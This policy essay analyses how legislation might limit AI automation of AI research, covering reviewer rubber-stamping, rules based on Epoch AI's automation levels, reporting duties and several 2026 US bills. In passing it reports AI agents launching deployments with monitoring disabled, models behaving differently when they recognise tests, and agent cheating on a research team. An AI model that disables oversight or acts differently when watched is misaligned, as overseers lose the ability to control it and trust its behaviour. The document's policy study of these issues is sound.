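A researcher who approves 300 proposals from AI agents in an eight-hour day has an average of at most 96 seconds for each. A court applying the European guidelines or the Californian conditions would ask whether the researcher could refuse a proposal without a manager's permission, and whether they understood the code well enough to have a reason to. It would also look at what the researcher saw on the screen, because a one-line summary written by the agent that made the proposal is not "all the relevant data".

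The court would then probably ask how often the researcher rejected a proposal. Three rejections out of 300 would be ambiguous, as is the falling rate at which Anthropic's staff correct Claude. A company could also tell its staff to reject a few harmless proposals each day to raise the number.

Companies also have a financial reason to want quick approvals. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Many users stop approving individual steps. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a personal summary of an Anthropic study, reports that new users put 20% of their work on automatic approval and experienced users over 40%. Those users may still watch the agent and interrupt it, but their agents' decisions would look solely automated under a test based on individual approvals.

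People never see most of what agents do in a large laboratory. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's published figures that the company escalates between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' work sessions for review. If a law treated every agent action as a decision, nearly all of those decisions would be solely automated, and the quality of the few human reviews would hardly matter.

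Article 22 avoids this problem by covering only decisions that significantly affect somebody. Research has no equivalent of a borrower who is refused a loan, so a drafter would need another measure of significance, such as a decision's effect on a new model's abilities or on the monitoring of agents. Even that could miss a lot. For example, the choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost looks like a technical detail, so a filter for significant decisions might well have excluded it.

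Pistillo and colleagues propose a more direct test of human judgment, in which a company mixes deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and counts how many of the flawed ones the reviewer overrides. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly projects fake images of weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays. Nobody has published such a test of the people who review AI agents' work.

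Results for one person would be imprecise. A researcher who caught 3 of 20 planted flaws could plausibly have a true detection rate from about 3% to 38%. People may also be more careful when they suspect a test, which would raise their measured detection rate above their usual one.

Testing reviewers with planted flaws would also not detect the influence that the 2026 trial measured, because the agent's options there were all defensible and a reviewer looking for errors would have found nothing to reject. To measure it, a company would have to copy the trial, randomly assigning its agents a preference on some real choices and checking how often staff followed it. Managers would probably dislike letting chance influence research decisions, but the loss should be small where both options are reasonable.

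If these findings hold, a SCHUFA-style test would be very broad. The participants' work was roughly AL3 on Epoch AI's scale, like most of the work Anthropic measured. If a court treated an agent's advice as the decision whenever people nearly always followed it, much of that work could count as automated, including work that a ban starting at AL4 would allow.

A law could instead regulate how agents give advice. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's own view first or present the best case for each option, and an inspector could check the software to see whether they do. But people in the trial who already had a view gave it up more than half the time when the agent disagreed. A court would have to work out whether they had been persuaded or had given in, and their accounts would be poor evidence.

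## What could a prohibition say if it were written in levels?

A law on how agents give advice would not limit how much of the work they do. A drafter who wanted such a limit could write Epoch AI's levels into a ban, and could attach them to single tasks, to lines of research, or to decisions about a company's next model. In plain words, the candidate rules might read:

- The task rule: no AI system may do a task in AI research with little or no human involvement (AL5).
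- The line rule: no company may run a line of research in which AI leads every task (AL4 or above).
- The decision rule: no AI system may set the direction of research for a company's next model, or authorize a decision about that model whose effects are severe or hard to reverse.

The decision rule has no number in it. It forbids full automation too, but only for two kinds of work.

| Case | Task rule | Line rule | Decision rule |
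|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Hyperparameter search | Banned if a curve-fitting program counts as AI | Legal if choosing the ranges counts as a task | Banned if it counts as AI and tunes the next model, because it picks experiments |
| Pipeline repair | Legal, because an engineer decides on deployment | Legal if that decision counts as a task | Legal |
| Autoresearch | Banned, unless reading the log in the morning counts as supervision | Banned, unless the line includes Karpathy's later work on a larger model | Legal, because the small model is not a company's next one |
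| Reward model | Banned if scoring an answer is a task, legal if the task is training the model | Legal, because people write the criteria | Legal, because it picks no experiments and approves nothing |
| Research team | Banned, unless choosing the problem or catching the cheating counts as involvement | Banned, unless choosing the problem counts as a task | Legal while the agents work on small test models |

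Only code completion is legal under all three rules on every reading. The decision rule could ban a 1970s optimiser and permit autoresearch, even though it sounds the strictest. It could ban the optimiser because direction-setting includes deciding which experiments to run, which is all the optimiser does.

### A ban on AL5 tasks

Whether a company breaks the task rule depends on how finely its work is divided into tasks. If each answer that a model scores for its successor's training is a task, a company could break the law millions of times in one training run. If training the whole model is one task, nothing reaches AL5. Although automatic scoring and filtering are routine in the industry, Anthropic's index recorded no AL5 work in August, presumably because its categories group such steps with work that people did.

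A firm could use the same flexibility to comply without changing how its agents work. Suppose an agent does 20 tasks in a row unsupervised. The firm could record them as one task, "speed up data loading", and have a manager check in once and approve the result. Its records would then show one legal AL4 task.

The rule has one practical advantage. Inspectors trying to prove AL5 could agree fairly easily that no employee's account opened the files, ran the code or answered the agent, whereas they would find it much harder to agree on whether an employee gave "close direction". But the rule would ban trivial work, such as an agent correcting a typo overnight, and allow the quarter of Anthropic's research that Claude led in August.

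### The same share, with and without closed lines

A legislature could instead cap the share of a company's research that AI leads. For example, two companies might each have 100 lines of research with 20 tasks per line, and AI might lead 400 of each company's 2,000 tasks.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI-led tasks are | 4 in every line | All 20 in each of 20 lines, none in the other 80 |
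| Company-wide share | 20% | 20% |
| Lines in which AI leads everything | 0 | 20 |

Both companies would meet a cap of 25%, although Company B already has 20 closed lines. If AI-led tasks were distributed at random, the probability that all 20 tasks in a given line were AI-led would be 0.2²⁰, or about one in a hundred trillion. An inspector who found a single closed line could therefore be sure that the company had organised the work that way.

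Apollo Research's November 2026 report, by Pistillo and colleagues, describes this problem, in which people may remain marginally involved in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in one line. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report levels for each category of task and flag any line in which every task is at AL4 or above. Under the line rule, running such a line would be an offence.

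The company-wide share is a poor guide to the number of closed lines until it is very high, because one human-led task is enough to keep a line open. With L lines of n tasks each and an AI-led share of s, the smallest possible number of closed lines is L(1 − n(1 − s)), or zero if that is negative. The two imaginary companies could have no closed lines at any share up to 95%, but at 96% they would each have at least 20. If Anthropic's work were divided the same way, its 26% share would be compatible with anywhere from 0 to 26 closed lines.

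The formula also shows how a company could evade the line rule. It could keep one human-led task in every line, 100 out of 2,000 tasks, and hand the other 95% to AI. It could also merge a closed line with a neighbouring one in which people still do something. If it merged every line into one called "improve the next model", that line would always include a human task.

The word "every" also makes the rule vulnerable to rating errors. Suppose raters put each task on the correct side of AL4 nine times out of ten, which is far better than the published agreement figures suggest. They would rate all 20 tasks of a truly closed line correctly only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Flagging any line with at least 17 tasks rated AL4 or above would catch 87% of closed lines, but also about a quarter of the lines in which people led three tasks. A regulator could follow up on flagged lines with a phone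 call, but a prosecutor would need to know which ones were false alarms.

Closed lines also differ in importance. Pistillo and colleagues contrast an agent told to make code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that designs new kinds of model. AI may lead every task in both cases, but only the automated researcher can shape what its successors are like. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest recording what agents may use, starting with how much computing power they can use on experiments without approval. A cap on the total used without approval would be harder to evade than the line rule, because merging lines doesn't change the total.

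### Decisions about the next model

The decision rule covers the part of the work where people have the most influence and spend the fewest hours. The decisions it covers are also easier to identify, at least when they are authorizations. Pistillo and colleagues report that senior staff, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still make the go/no-go decisions. An inspector could find those people and ask them what they knew when they signed.

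A statute would have to list the decisions. The candidates in Pistillo and colleagues include approving a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and retiring a model. Epoch AI's task list includes some of these, such as committing large amounts of computing power, but not weakening the oversight of agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which.

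A firm could get round the rule by splitting a large training run into ten small ones, each starting from the previous one's saved model and each too small to need approval. Pistillo and colleagues' list of consequential decisions would prevent this because it includes building on a saved model, so a person would have to approve every continuation, however small.

Direction-setting is much harder to police than authorization. A firm could have its agents draw up a shortlist for a researcher, whose choice might be nominal. It could also let agents explore freely on small models and then have a person "choose" to apply the winning method to the next large one. A drafter might do better to ban authorization by AI and require only reports on direction-setting.

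Agents may also take a reserved decision without being told to. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Under the decision rule that would be an offence because it weakened oversight, even though people at OpenAI may not have intended it. A statute could punish the company for lacking controls or for concealing the incident, which is fairer than holding an engineer responsible for the agent's choice.

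The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, takes a similar approach to weapons. It would bar the Defense Department from developing or using autonomous weapons, with exceptions for uses such as intercepting missiles. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition relies on the verbs "select" and "engage" instead of a scale. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise targets, as long as an operator selects them.

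A drafter could adapt the definition to systems that, once started, can select and run experiments without further intervention by a researcher. That would cover autoresearch, but also the hyperparameter search, and it would permit an agent to rank experiments for a person who always picks the top one. The U.S. Senate bill addresses the second weakness in its accountability rules. They require the responsible person to have training in the system's failure modes, the information needed to understand its recommendations where feasible, and the "practical ability" to pause or override it. Inspectors could check those conditions more easily than "close direction", though a well-trained person can still approve every recommendation.

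### Reporting levels instead of banning them

Supporters of a ban written in levels can fairly answer that every legal line has awkward cases near it. A limit on automation covers conduct that a capability limit does not, and it lets companies keep strong models. A legislature could set the limit high at first and lower it later. Waiting for a better measure also has a drawback when AI-led work spreads as fast as it has at Anthropic. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) mention that policymakers may have to consider minimum levels of human involvement, which would also limit automation.

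Organisations that work with such measures mostly want them for reporting. Epoch AI made its levels to improve forecasts. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and say that none is sufficient alone. They focus most on the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code than people can check, or narrow it by giving reviewers better tools and more time. A rise in AI's share of high-stakes decisions would be ambiguous alone, as would a rise in the defects companies find in its work, but Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if both happened together.

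Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. That would protect trade secrets, but an industry-wide total would hide closed lines even more than a company-wide total does. Flagging closed lines to regulators, as Apollo Research proposes, would solve this if only the public were limited to the totals.

Apollo Research wants a federal standard from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI reports its agents' success rates by Epoch AI's task categories but does not report automation levels, so nobody can compare its figures with Anthropic's. They also want independent examiners because voluntary access has limits. For example, the plan to verify how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through METR's assessment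 of Anthropic.

Two other bodies use levels in this way, according to Pistillo and colleagues. California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state require companies to report automation levels. A RAND Corporation report from October, by Gopal Sarma, Rachel Steratore and colleagues, treats an agent's level of autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it needs. A legislature could then make duties grow with the level instead of starting all at once, so a disagreement over whether AL3 or AL4 applied would lead to some extra monitoring for a company and no prison sentences.

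Of the bills before Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act comes closest to a reporting duty. Besides the disclosures, the House draft would require each evaluation under a testing agreement to cover the model's ability to do AI research by itself, and would have the federal standards institute track trends in that ability. The government would then have some idea of what a model could do and how much the company had let AI do, and could investigate if the two differed widely.

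The U.S. Senate bill would also require companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department to report any "materially concerning model behavior" they had not already disclosed, normally within seven days. The examples include "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems". The bill does not define that phrase or make clear whether a company must report when a model can do such research or only when it does. Because the list covers model behaviour, a company that deliberately gave its agents a whole line of research could also argue that nothing unexpected had happened. These gaps are tolerable in a reporting duty because the Secretary of Defense would have to publish guidance with examples within 90 days.

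Shares of work also stop being informative as AI use grows. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. One person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. Almost any amount of human work would be a negligible share of such a total, whether people made every important choice or none.

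Reporting also stops nothing by itself, and its accuracy depends on what governments do with the reports. A company has little reason to understate a figure that has no consequences, but more reason if a high figure can trigger an order. Two House bills from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers over AI to the secretaries of commerce and homeland security, respectively. Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments need to know how far automation has gone before they can use such powers well. That is a good reason for reporting, but using the reports this way also gives companies a reason to understate their automation.

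### Tests that do not use automation levels

Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, suggests asking who may change a system. The paper, which covers software such as databases and schedulers, separates carrying out a decision from having the authority to revise how the system makes it. A learned program that picks which data to delete from a cache carries out millions of decisions, but it lacks that authority if only engineers can alter it. Tan ranks systems by how much AI may change on its own. A self-tuning system adjusts its settings, a self-rewriting one replaces its code, and a self-architecting one redesigns its structure.

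This distinguishes the optimiser, which only changes settings, from the autoresearch agent, which rewrites the training code. An inspector could check much of this from the agent's file permissions, without judging how closely anyone had supervised it. Tan also leaves the system's purpose and what counts as correct to people, and expects an auditable certificate as proof of the system's grade.

The reward model does badly on this test. Tan classes a trained model's weights as settings, so a model that shapes its successor's weights would rank with the optimiser at the lowest level. The border between settings and code is also a matter of convention, as Tan acknowledges, since the same number is a setting in a configuration file but code when written into the program. A firm could therefore turn its training method into a very large set of options and let an agent choose among them. The agent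 would have about as much freedom as before but would officially only be tuning settings.

Rearranging work within a company in this way doesn't affect whether a model crosses a capability threshold, because evaluators test the model itself. This is the best argument for such thresholds, and it is strong when companies keep their records private. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

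Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan, and a company can calculate that number before it starts training. Automated research could undermine this threshold, because much of that research is on how to train with fewer operations. A run that needed 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would fall below the threshold if it used 11% fewer, and Karpathy's agent cut training time on a small model by that much.

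A legislature could also regulate the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Pistillo and colleagues report that the company has announced it may soon meet that threshold. This test measures the loss of reaction time directly and would cover work at AL3 as well as AL4. But nobody can calculate acceleration in advance, and estimates of it are imprecise. If a law set the limit at twice the earlier pace, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would not settle whether Anthropic had exceeded it. A regulator could reasonably order a slowdown based on such an estimate, but an individual engineer could hardly be guilty of exceeding the limit.

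### Twenty years in prison

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would need the clearest definition of all because of its penalties. Its sponsors described its target in different ways even before they introduced it. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence", while the summary that Sanders and Casar released the same day set the lower standard of matching people. The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach that standard, so a developer would have to foresee how easily others could modify a model to reach it.

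The later wording that Stan reports, which requires a system to beat people in most domains or tasks, is clearer about the comparison but creates a problem like Oklahoma's "locality". There is no agreed list of human tasks, so nobody can say when a model beats people at most of them. The list could treat law as one task or as a thousand. It is also unclear whether the comparison is with an average adult or a specialist. A company whose model was far better than any person at nearly everything would have fair notice that the ban applied, but a company whose model beat most professionals at about half of the tasks its evaluators happened to test would have to guess whether it did.

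Reports of the bill also differ on self-modification, which Roll Call lists among the traits the bill would ban and Stan describes as a warning sign. If Roll Call is right, the penalties could apply to a great deal of existing software. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The escapes that the sponsors cite in support of the bill make this objection somewhat more plausible.

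Under the vagueness doctrine, a court could uphold part of the prohibition by punishing only people who knew that their system met the definition. Cappelletti reports that the 20-year maximum penalty would apply only "in some cases", so the bill may already reserve it for the worst conduct.

The same penalties would be poorly suited to the three candidate rules. An engineer would risk prison over the difference between AL4 and AL5, or over whether a chore counted as part of a line of research, even though colleagues who know the work disagree about its level. Inspectors would have the kind of discretion that the Supreme Court objected to in *Kolender*. The authorization half of the decision rule comes closest to giving fair notice, provided that the statute lists the decisions, because executives know whether they approved a training run.

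According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the bill would also punish attempts to "circumvent" its prohibitions. Such a clause may help against firms that restructure their work, but it is hard to apply to a rule about automation. A company that keeps one human task in every line because the law requires it is complying. If the task is pointless, the company is arguably circumventing the law, and a court would again have to judge how much human involvement is enough.

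Licensing could settle such arguments earlier. After the pause, according to Stan, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. Companies would also have to submit plans before starting development, according to Roll Call. A plan could state which tasks AI would lead, which decisions people would keep and how much computing power agents could use on their own. The offence would then be departing from the plan, so the company would know its limits in advance. But companies would probably write their plans as loosely as the department allowed, and research changes direction so often that they would be asking for amendments within weeks.
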